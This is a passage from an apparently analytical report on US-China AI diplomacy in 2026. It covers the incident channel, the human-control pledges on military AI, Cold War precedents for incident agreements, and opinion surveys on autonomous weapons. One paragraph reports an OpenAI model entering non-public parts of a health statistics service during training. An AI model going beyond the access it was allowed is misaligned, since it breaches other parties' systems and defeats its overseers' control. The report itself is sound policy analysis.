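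The negotiators who prepared the summit were economic officials. On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, at the New York offices of the bank JPMorgan Chase. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue through which each government would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Bessent called the meeting a great success. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a report on trade that mentions AI only in one sentence at the end.

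Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of the technology, with the next exchange by November. They would also create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

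China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs included a paragraph on AI in its September readout, which it had not done in May. Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and prevent misuse together. He added that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters after the visit that the presidents had agreed to make good use of "AI dialogue mechanisms". He did not mention the incident channel in his remarks, which appear in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

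Wang, China's most senior diplomat, evidently did not consider the channel an achievement worth mentioning to the Chinese press, although it was the most specific AI commitment that Washington announced. His omission does not mean that China rejected the channel, since CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the announcement to both governments.

The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but Chinese accounts of the September and November summits still call it artificial intelligence. The difference could affect whether an officer reports an incident, because a simple fault in a drone's recognition software is an AI failure, but few people would call the software superintelligent.

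Berkowitz notes that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. CBS News reports that the same summit also produced a separate agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, and the governments had not explained how the channel would fit with it. If an American drone fired on a Chinese coastguard ship, officials could reasonably treat the shooting as an AI incident, a military crisis or both. Bessent and He, who had discussed AI before the summit, are responsible for economic policy, not military operations.

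The presidents also disagreed about how far to go, with Xi urging safeguards and Trump resisting new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In his briefing, Wang said he took the presidents' idea of a relationship based on "fairness" to include rejecting zero-sum competition and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Li Chijiang made a similar demand about military AI. The White House had also used the word "fairness" in May, but the administration has never accepted that fairness requires it to give up a lead.

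Outsiders could in principle check whether another exchange takes place by November, as promised. They can also learn whether a hotline exists, but they may never hear about a call on it, since two governments that had just avoided a clash might both prefer to keep it quiet.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the SI Dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

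Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026, at the end of the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on a principle for military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the principle. Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that people must be involved before either side launched a "major military operation".

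China's readout does not confirm this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He is speaking of AI in general, and the sentence does not mention the military. The readout also presents human control as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement between the presidents, and includes no reply from Trump on the subject. The White House does not appear to have published a fact sheet on the Shenzhen meeting, so Bessent's interview is the main evidence for the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

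Beijing may have accepted the principle privately and chosen not to publicise it. Or Bessent may have presented Xi's general phrase, which Xi had also used in September, as a more specific agreement than Xi thought he was making. The second explanation is somewhat more likely, because Beijing published the sentence on nuclear weapons after agreeing to it in Lima. China has not publicly contradicted Bessent, but it had little to gain from an argument weeks before the next summit.

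The statements on human control differ a good deal in what they cover.

| Statement | Where it appears | What people should control or take part in | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both readouts | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Whether software may judge that an attack has begun |
| Xi in Washington, September 2026 | Chinese readout | AI in general | Whether this includes weapons |
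| Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Chinese readout | AI in general, "always" | Whether this includes weapons |
| Bessent's broad version of Shenzhen | Television interview | Any military decision that AI makes | What counts as being involved |
| Bessent's narrow version of Shenzhen | The same interview | Major military actions | What counts as major, and who judges |

Bessent's broad version sounds like the strictest promise any American official has made about military AI. If it meant that a person must approve every shot, the Pentagon would have to rewrite Directive 3000.09, which lets it field autonomous weapons after a senior review, and change how warships defend themselves against incoming missiles. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced either change. "Involved" probably means something much weaker, a standard that even the Patriot crews of 2003 would have met.

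The narrow version permits even more. An admiral could order a blockade and send out drones that choose every target themselves without breaking the promise, because a person launched the operation. "Major" also leaves out the encounters that worry Horowitz and Fedasiuk most. When a patrol drone jams a warship's radar and the warship fires back, neither act is a major operation, but the exchange could become one. Washington might also regard the loss of a small patrol vessel as minor when Beijing did not.

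Xi's phrase could refer to anything from weapons to chatbots. Xi and Bessent could each mean what he said without having agreed about any particular weapon.

Nobody outside the two governments can check whether either military follows the Shenzhen principle. If the Pentagon's overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 required a person's approval for major operations, and defined "major", that would be good evidence that Bessent had described a real commitment. China's compliance would be harder to judge because it publishes no comparable rule for the PLA.

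Trump's other statements that week give little reason to expect a detailed text. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he opposed worldwide rules on the day he met Xi. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent saw no contradiction and said the promise about military operations had "nothing to do with competition". That may be true of nuclear launches but is much less clear for targeting and air defence.

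### The dialogue by early December

It is unclear whether officials held the exchange the White House had promised by November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the SI Dialogue, so the administration may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. By early December neither government appeared to have published a date, a list of participants or any results for a separate session. There was no public sign of the shared testing practices Bessent had expected, or of a definition of an SI incident.

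Regular, announced meetings were one of the few promises in this record that outsiders could check, though officials could have met without announcing it, and the early stages of a useful channel might well be secret. After Woodside, officials took six months to meet and never held a second session. If the same happens with the new dialogue, the incident channel could formally exist without the definitions officials need to decide when to use it.

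Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what both governments now call a relationship of "strategic stability". They could use the plan to define human control in a single text that both would publish. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, the matters left for that meeting are a set of tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.

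## How agreements on dangerous incidents have worked

The incident channel has no published rules yet, but the United States has made similar arrangements before. It signed agreements on dangerous incidents with the Soviet Union in 1971 and 1972, and it has had a hotline to Beijing since 1998. The Soviet agreements reduced some dangers, but the lines to Beijing have often failed in the crises where they were most needed.

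### The 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war

American and Soviet negotiators discussing limits on missiles found early on that both sides worried about an accidental war, and on 30 September 1971 their governments signed an agreement to reduce that risk. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State) requires each government to notify the other immediately if an accident, an unauthorised act or something unexplained might detonate one of its nuclear weapons. It must also try to disarm or destroy the weapon. Each government must also report at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if someone appears to be interfering with those systems. Both reporting duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. A government must also give notice before launching a missile that will fly beyond its own territory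 towards the other country. Urgent messages go over the hotline that the two governments set up in 1963.

Each government judges whether an incident on its own side could lead to war, so it can easily decide not to report one. The Soviet Union does not appear to have told Washington about the false alarm of September 1983, which became public only in the 1990s. Soviet officers had dismissed the alarm quickly, so Moscow could have argued that no risk remained. Reporting it would also have revealed to the Americans that sunlight could cause false warnings from Soviet satellites.

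The duty to announce launches has lasted better, probably because American satellites would detect a missile that Moscow failed to announce. The U.S. Department of State explains that the early agreements covered only some launches, so in 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023 but said it would keep sending these notices.

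### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided. Both navies recognised that an unexpected incident could lead to a world war, according to the US Naval History and Heritage Command. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted more than two years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the resulting agreement in May 1972.

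Under the agreement, ships must stay far enough apart to avoid collisions, keep out of each other's formations and use international signals when they manoeuvre close together. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Spy ships must keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance" (quoted in Raynova 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex*).

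The Soviet delegation wanted the agreement to set distances in metres, but the two sides settled for general rules without them and agreed that they could return to the question, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The United States also insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. A submarine that had to signal or keep its distance would have given away its position.

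Officers from the two navies met every year to review recent incidents, and naval attachés passed on complaints between meetings. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Washington cut many other contacts.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the former submarine officer Thomas Shugart, finds that the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. Relations between the two countries were also improving in 1972, so the agreement may not account for all of the reduction.

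In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in coastal waters of the Black Sea. Washington claimed a right to sail through those waters, and Moscow denied it. Rules about how ships should behave could not settle whether the American ships were allowed to be there. The two governments dealt with that question in a separate statement on the law in 1989.

### The record between Washington and Beijing

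In January 1998 China and the United States signed an agreement on a "Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety" (FAS), usually known as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It set up regular talks but no rules like those in the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, and the Hainan collision came three years later.

In 2014 the navies of the western Pacific, including those of the United States and China, adopted a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. That year the American and Chinese defence ministries also signed memoranda on announcing major military activities and on safe behaviour when their ships meet, and they added rules for aircraft in 2015. CNAS notes that Chinese warships still risked collisions with American ones in 2018 and 2023. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts in two years, more than in the previous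 decade. That count depends on what the Pentagon considers risky, and nobody knows how many intercepts there would have been without the rules.

The telephone lines have a worse record. The two militaries have had a Defense Telephone Link since 2008, in addition to the Beijing–Washington hotline of 1998. A call on the link requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The table combines their account with Ruhl's in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024).

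| Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
| Hainan collision, 2001 | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
| Chinese fears of an American attack, 2020 | General Mark Milley reportedly used the defence link to reassure his Chinese counterpart |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | China left the defence link dormant and cancelled other military talks |
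| Chinese balloon over the United States, 2023 | China left the defence link dormant |

The Belgrade case is the most relevant to AI because American officials wanted to explain an accident, which is the purpose of the incident channel. President Clinton could not reach Jiang Zemin, China's leader, until a week after the bombing. In 2020, by contrast, Chinese officers feared an attack and had good reason to pick up the phone. Ruhl points out that most crisis communications are secret, so the public record may make the hotlines look less effective than they are.

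Shugart thinks China treats military contacts as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, though they may be most useful when relations are at their worst. Carla Freeman also blames China's rigid hierarchy, which discourages junior officers from taking the initiative with Americans, AsiaOne reports. But Beijing can notify Washington when it wants to, as it did before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

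### China's objection to safety rules

On 3 June 2023 a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. The next day Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a conference in Singapore that the best way to prevent such incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace. On this view, rules that make close American patrols safer will lead the United States to send more of them, which is another case of risk compensation.

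Suppose each close American flight has one chance in 10,000 of ending in a collision, and there are 1,000 flights a year. The two countries could then expect a collision about every ten years. If new rules halved the chance per flight, the yearly risk would return to its old level only if Washington doubled its flights. That seems unlikely, because the number of flights depends mainly on what Washington wants to learn about Chinese forces and what it wants to show its allies. But Beijing objects to the flights as well as the collisions, so it could see even a modest increase as a loss.

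The Soviet Union had less reason than China to object to rules for encounters, because its ships followed American fleets far from home and both navies needed protection. Most encounters between American and Chinese forces happen near China. Beijing may become more interested in rules as its navy makes more distant voyages, like the one Chinese warships made around Australia in 2025. China's objection is stronger for drones, since leaders may order more patrols when no pilots are at risk.

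### Proposals for AI incidents

Lonergan thinks the Cold War record can help judge the new channel, but cautions that the rivalry and the technology are both different now. The main proposals draw on that record in different ways.

In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement that could include a hotline. They hoped for rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. For example, each country could announce that its autonomous ships would fire only if fired on, which would give other navies a reason to hold their fire. That works only if the ship can recognise an attack, because a ship that mistook a flare for a missile would break the promise without anyone intending it to. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that rules can collapse when new weapons cannot follow them safely. In the First World War, submarines could not obey the old laws on capturing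 ships without surfacing and exposing themselves, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

Shugart concentrates on drone behavior that a rival can check. A navy can usually see where a drone is, how it moves and which lights it shows, but not whether software is steering it or when it will shoot. He wants both countries to provide, where feasible, radio frequencies that crewed ships can use to contact drones, to avoid blinding drones' sensors and to keep nuclear weapons off drones. Either side could suspend every rule except the nuclear one. If China refused, the United States and its allies could adopt the rules alone. He expects that a government might set the rules aside in a serious crisis, when drones could let it respond at lower stakes. He also notes that a rival might provoke a drone just to study its reaction.

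Two proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Godek and Elmgren want a standing dialogue modelled partly on the 1998 maritime agreement. Officials would define AI incidents, agree on how to report them, and review them afterwards, with help from engineers and companies. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, Elmgren and Koh proposed a narrower, voluntary communication line for urgent events. They define an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response.

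Elmgren and Koh would put civilian agencies in charge of the line, because political disputes may disrupt military contacts more easily. Under one option, the State Department would run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers, and China's Foreign Ministry would work with the country's internet regulator. The line would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state to keep it technical, but the two sides often need the call to establish whether an act was hostile.

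Ruhl would copy the 1971 agreement more closely. He suggests that governments could announce major AI training runs and the deployment of new military AI systems. Missile launches were easy to announce because the other side would see them anyway, but Washington would have much less reason to announce a secret training run.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge the two governments to make a habit of talking before an emergency. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. According to the Institute's *Ahead of Beijing*, its staff have also adapted intelligence agencies' warning methods to look for early signs that people are losing control of an AI system. Such signs would give officials something to discuss before anyone was hurt.

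| Arrangement | What it covers | When governments or crews act | Who runs it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement | Nuclear weapons and warning systems | After an incident that could lead to nuclear war, and before some missile launches | Governments, by hotline | Consultations when both agree |
| 1972 agreement | Ships and aircraft at sea | Whenever they meet | Captains and pilots | Yearly meeting of the two navies |
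| Autonomous incidents agreement | Autonomous systems, especially at sea and in the air | Before deployments in disputed areas, and after incidents | The two militaries | Military consultations |
| Shugart's measures | Uncrewed ships and aircraft | During encounters, and when operators lose control | The two militaries | Possibly through existing maritime talks |
| AI Risk and Incident Dialogue | Civilian and military AI | Under procedures that the dialogue would develop | A coordinating group with specialist subgroups | Consultation after an incident |
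| Elmgren and Koh's line | Malfunctions, theft, and misuse by non-state groups | When an incident needs an urgent, large-scale response | Civilian agencies | Routine exchanges and periodic renewal |
| Incident channel | "SI" models | After a "serious" incident | Unpublished | Unpublished |

### An invented incident

Suppose an unarmed American drone boat loses its satellite link at night in the South China Sea. Its software mistakes a Chinese frigate for the American ship it was escorting, so the boat follows the frigate at a hundred metres, copying every turn. The frigate's captain knows that Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with explosive drone boats.

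It is 1.10 pm in Washington. The boat's operators know only that the link has failed, which could mean a broken antenna, a software fault or Chinese jamming. If they suspect jamming, they will hesitate to call it an accident. Someone must also decide whether navigation software counts as AI. If a civilian agency runs the channel, the navy has to brief it before anyone can call, and doing all this in forty minutes would be quick.

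The American official should give the boat's position and the time it lost contact, and say that it is unarmed, that nobody ordered it to follow the frigate, and that the navy is trying to stop it. The official should ask that the frigate keep clear but should not guess at the cause, since India later changed the first explanation it gave in 2022.

Beijing can check part of this message. The frigate's crew can see the boat's position and turns, and Chinese listening posts might detect that it has stopped transmitting. But they cannot tell whether someone programmed the boat to follow the frigate, or whether it carries hidden explosives.

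Delay is the most likely reason the warning would fail. The Chinese official on duty has to wake a superior, and the warning has to pass from a ministry to the navy and then to the ship. The captain may open fire before it arrives. Even then, the call could stop either government from treating those shots as the start of a battle. If the boat had rammed the frigate and killed sailors, Beijing might not answer at all, as in 1999. A written message would help, because an official can receive one without authority to reply. The Washington–Moscow hotline uses text rather than voice, partly to give leaders time to think.

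A signal from the boat itself would be faster. International collision rules already require a ship whose crew cannot manoeuvre it properly to show two red lights, one above the other, and CNAS recommends that drones have some way to show that their operators have lost control. If the boat had switched on those lights when its link failed, the captain would have been warned within seconds, though a suspicious captain might have thought it was a trick.

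### What would trigger an alert

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the American proposal in September covered AI incidents that threatened national security. By November, Bessent was describing warnings about a serious incident involving a government's own SI models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A model could cause a serious incident without threatening national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

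The American operation against a Chinese cargo ship in spring 2026 is a difficult case for any threshold. A source told CNN that a chatbot's false report "almost started a war", according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. But nobody boarded the ship, so Elmgren and Koh's definition might not cover the incident. Beijing may also have learned of the operation only from the press. The 1971 agreement at least required governments to report some false alarms, though they did not always do so.

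In another case, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during training and evaluation in June 2026. It found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would probably have wanted a call, but Washington might have left the matter to the company.

It is also unclear which office in each government would handle an AI incident. China's Foreign Ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for it, according to AsiaOne. Asia Society lists eight Chinese government, Party and military bodies with a stake in AI safety, and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models.

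Neither government has said publicly whether the recipient of an alert must reply, whether the messages will stay confidential, or how often operators will test the line. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline tested it every hour.

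## Whether talk of accidents has slowed the race

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up an incident channel, and Bessent had described a promise about human control of military AI. These commitments do not show that talk of accidents has slowed the race, because a government can keep all of them and still build the same weapons at the same speed.

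Better evidence would be a sacrifice that a country focused on winning the race would not be expected to make. A navy might keep a drone in port until it passed a test, even though its rival had already sent a similar one to sea. A government might move money from buying weapons to testing them, or drop a trade restriction to keep safety talks going. Officials might also stop describing a lead as the goal, but that would be weaker evidence because language is easy to change.

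Even actions that require a sacrifice can be ambiguous. The Pentagon might test a drone for longer simply because it keeps crashing. Tighter chip controls do not prove that Washington is indifferent to accidents, since McGuire wants both tighter controls and a dialogue on safety. Comparing several months of promises with what each government did in the same weeks is more useful.

### The autumn of 2026

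| Period | Competitive measures | Cooperation or restraint |
|---|---|---|
| September | US agencies accuse six Chinese firms of copying American models. Trump says he wants to leave the technology "exactly where it is" | The presidents agree on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| October | Washington bars its civilian agencies from using Chinese AI and imposes sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets | China protests but asks Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue |
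| 10 to 20 November | Washington restricts remote access to AI chips. China threatens countermeasures | Bessent announces plans to share testing methods, then an agreement on human involvement in major military operations |
| Late November | The Pentagon sets deadlines for its Autonomous Warfare Command | China extends a pause on export curbs on three metals |

On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not illegal in itself, though American companies' terms of use restrict it. A week before the Washington summit, AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) described the two governments as still at odds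 over copying, chips and regulation.

On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi spoke that day about keeping AI under human control, which The Business Times took as some openness to setting limits. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, pointed out that officials were discussing guardrails while Trump rejected them in public. Trump could approve a phone line and still oppose guardrails, so the contradiction may be smaller than it looks.

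The chip rule followed a similar pattern. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them, and on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Exporters now need licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

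The rule may slow Chinese AI more than any talk of accidents has. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. But people who see AI development as a race would recommend slowing a competitor.

China competed too. Roytburg describes Beijing courting other countries with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. On 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington kept the chip rule. But about a week later China had extended its pause on export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which makers of chips and weapons need, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The newspaper gives two reasons, both unrelated to accidents. Xi wanted stable relations before a Communist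 Party leadership congress in 2027, and he was waiting to see how Washington enforced the rule.

The most direct evidence of a slowdown would come from the weapons themselves, and the American evidence is discouraging. The Pentagon's memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command, whose mission is to build drones quickly and in large numbers, came 11 days after the Shenzhen meeting. By then the revision of Directive 3000.09, which could have turned Bessent's principle into a rule, was nearly three months late. No comparable public evidence exists for the PLA.

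### Whether competition undercuts the safety talks

Bessent claims that rivalry over AI will not affect the agreement on human involvement in military operations. This is plausible in one sense, because both countries can require a person to order a major attack, whatever chips they own.

China's behaviour that autumn also supports him. It had suspended other talks over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024. But in October 2026 its commerce ministry condemned the American order against Chinese AI and then urged Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington issued the chip rule.

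However, Chinese officials link chip controls to the AI dialogue. In the October statement, they asked Washington to honour the consensus between the two presidents and mentioned the AI dialogue in the same sentence. In November the commerce ministry said the chip rule departed from that consensus, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Beijing could use the same argument if it ever wanted to suspend the dialogue over chips.

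In the same interview in which he separated the subjects, Bessent also connected them by giving safety as a reason to stay ahead. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, AsiaOne reports. Washington also uses the same term for the technology it wants to keep from China and the danger it wants to manage with China. The chip rule is about remote access to "American super intelligence technology", and the dialogue with China is about "super intelligence" too.

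Competition is likely to do the most damage where cooperation requires technical detail. An American official who believes that Chinese companies are copying American models has a good reason to share as little as possible about how to test them. A phone line for incidents requires much less trust. Competition could therefore leave that line intact while removing the useful technical content from the dialogue.

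### Race talk and safety rules at home

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks that treating AI development as a race harms each country from within. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", his name for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief reduces international efforts to statements of principle, because a government that fears falling behind will not accept binding limits.

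The belief that deregulating AI makes a country more secure depends on three assumptions: that the country can turn extra speed into a lasting lead, that regulation substantially slows its companies, and that the lead adds more security than dropping the rules removes. Abiri rejects all three. He argues that a lead would not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He cites companies that say clear rules help them develop products faster. He also argues that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to disinformation, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control.

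His American examples are easy to recognise. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the ban's supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

The evidence from China is more circumstantial, as Abiri acknowledges, because Chinese officials debate rules in private. In 2023 regulators dropped a draft requirement that companies obtain a licence before offering generative AI, but they kept security assessments and the requirement to follow "core socialist values". Chinese leaders who feared losing the race were apparently still unwilling to loosen political control.

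Companies dislike regulation for commercial reasons, and would probably have opposed these rules even if China had no AI industry. Talk of a race with China gives them a patriotic argument, but it does not always succeed. The ten-year ban never became law, and California and New York have since passed their incident-reporting laws. Abiri's argument is stronger for the military, where Trump's June 2026 memorandum reversed several oversight requirements to speed up adoption.

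Talk of danger has changed behaviour in some AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Such a sacrifice would count as evidence if a military made it. But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and endanger American security, so seeing AI development as a race still limits how long a company can wait. Trump played down the need to slow down. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI for competition makes bold joint action very difficult.

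### How people respond to talk of accidents

The best evidence suggests that warnings about accidents affect public opinion on military AI mainly by making people want more accurate weapons. If the warnings instead made people less willing to accept military AI, leaders might have a political reason to slow down.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 article in Security Studies, reports a June 2022 experiment in which 999 American adults read a story about a UN-mandated operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. In the story, a commander could attack a suspected training camp with either a drone whose human pilot chose the target or one that chose the target itself. The experiment randomly varied what participants read about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

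Only 7% of participants preferred the autonomous drone when the story gave no information about the risk. The researchers' odds ratios imply that the share rose to about 13% when the two drones were equally likely to make a mistake, and to about 60% when the piloted drone was modestly more likely to make one. A larger difference in risk did not significantly increase the share further. Telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

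A separate survey of 300 Americans helps explain the low starting point. On average, respondents guessed that an autonomous drone had a 55% risk of hitting the wrong target, compared with 37% for a piloted one. But even people who thought the risks were about equal tended to prefer the human pilot, so accidents were not their only objection.

These results weaken the hope that talk of accidents will slow the race. A government can answer fear of accidents by withholding a weapon or by claiming to have improved it, and the second answer seems to satisfy many people. Officials could therefore use safety tests to win support for fielding autonomous weapons faster. The scenario involves Boko Haram, so it also leaves out the danger that matters most between the United States and China, that one side will mistake a faulty drone for the start of a nuclear war.

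In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues extended this kind of experiment to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded to the risk in similar ways, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were the most supportive of autonomous weapons. The similar responses to risk suggest that American and Chinese officials could explain accident risk to their publics in much the same terms. But if the type of enemy matters little, people may be no more cautious about using these weapons against another state, where a mistake could be far more dangerous.

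In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the lowest average rating in every country, but that average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

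The researchers then calculated how people's other views related to their support. The figures below put those views on a common scale. A positive number means that people who held the view more strongly were more supportive.

| View | All six uses | Fully autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AI is risky for society | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Letting machines make life-and-death decisions is wrong in principle | −0.02 | −0.17 |

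Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of its military use, but they were slightly more supportive, even of the fully autonomous system. Some may have reasoned that their own country must have such a powerful and dangerous technology, which is how someone who sees AI development as a race would interpret a warning. Others may have thought AI important, for better and worse, and some may simply give high scores to most survey statements. Confidence in international rules was also associated with more support for military AI, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

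The survey did not test the accident frame directly. Its questions about risk covered unemployment, voter manipulation, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity, but not faulty weapons. Trust in China had no clear connection with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan, which counts against the idea that rivalry with China drives public support.

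Older evidence suggests that the two ways of talking about AI can grow together. In *Mainframes* (2020), Imbrie, Dunham and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years. The number that described AI as a competition rose, but their share of all articles about AI fell because coverage of other aspects of AI grew faster. The study predates the spread of chatbots and Trump's talk of dominance, and counting articles cannot show what readers or officials came to believe.

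### What public opinion shows about leaders

In these surveys, people in both China and the United States were least comfortable with machines that kill without human intervention, so a leader who promises human control is unlikely to face much opposition at home. The surveys suggest little public pressure to go further, since people in all nine countries, on average, accepted using AI to identify targets for air strikes.

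Opinion surveys cannot show that leaders will do what the public wants. Jungherr and colleagues did not study how governments respond to opinion, and Chinese leaders do not have to win elections. Chinese respondents may also be cautious when answering questions about their military. Even in a democracy, officials can react differently from voters, as British MPs did in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments.

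Officials can also influence public opinion. If presidents tell people for years that whoever leads in AI will dominate, survey respondents may hold that view because they have heard it so often. None of these studies followed the same people as officials changed their language, and none tested whether hearing about accidents made people more willing to cooperate with a rival.

### Protection, cover or no effect

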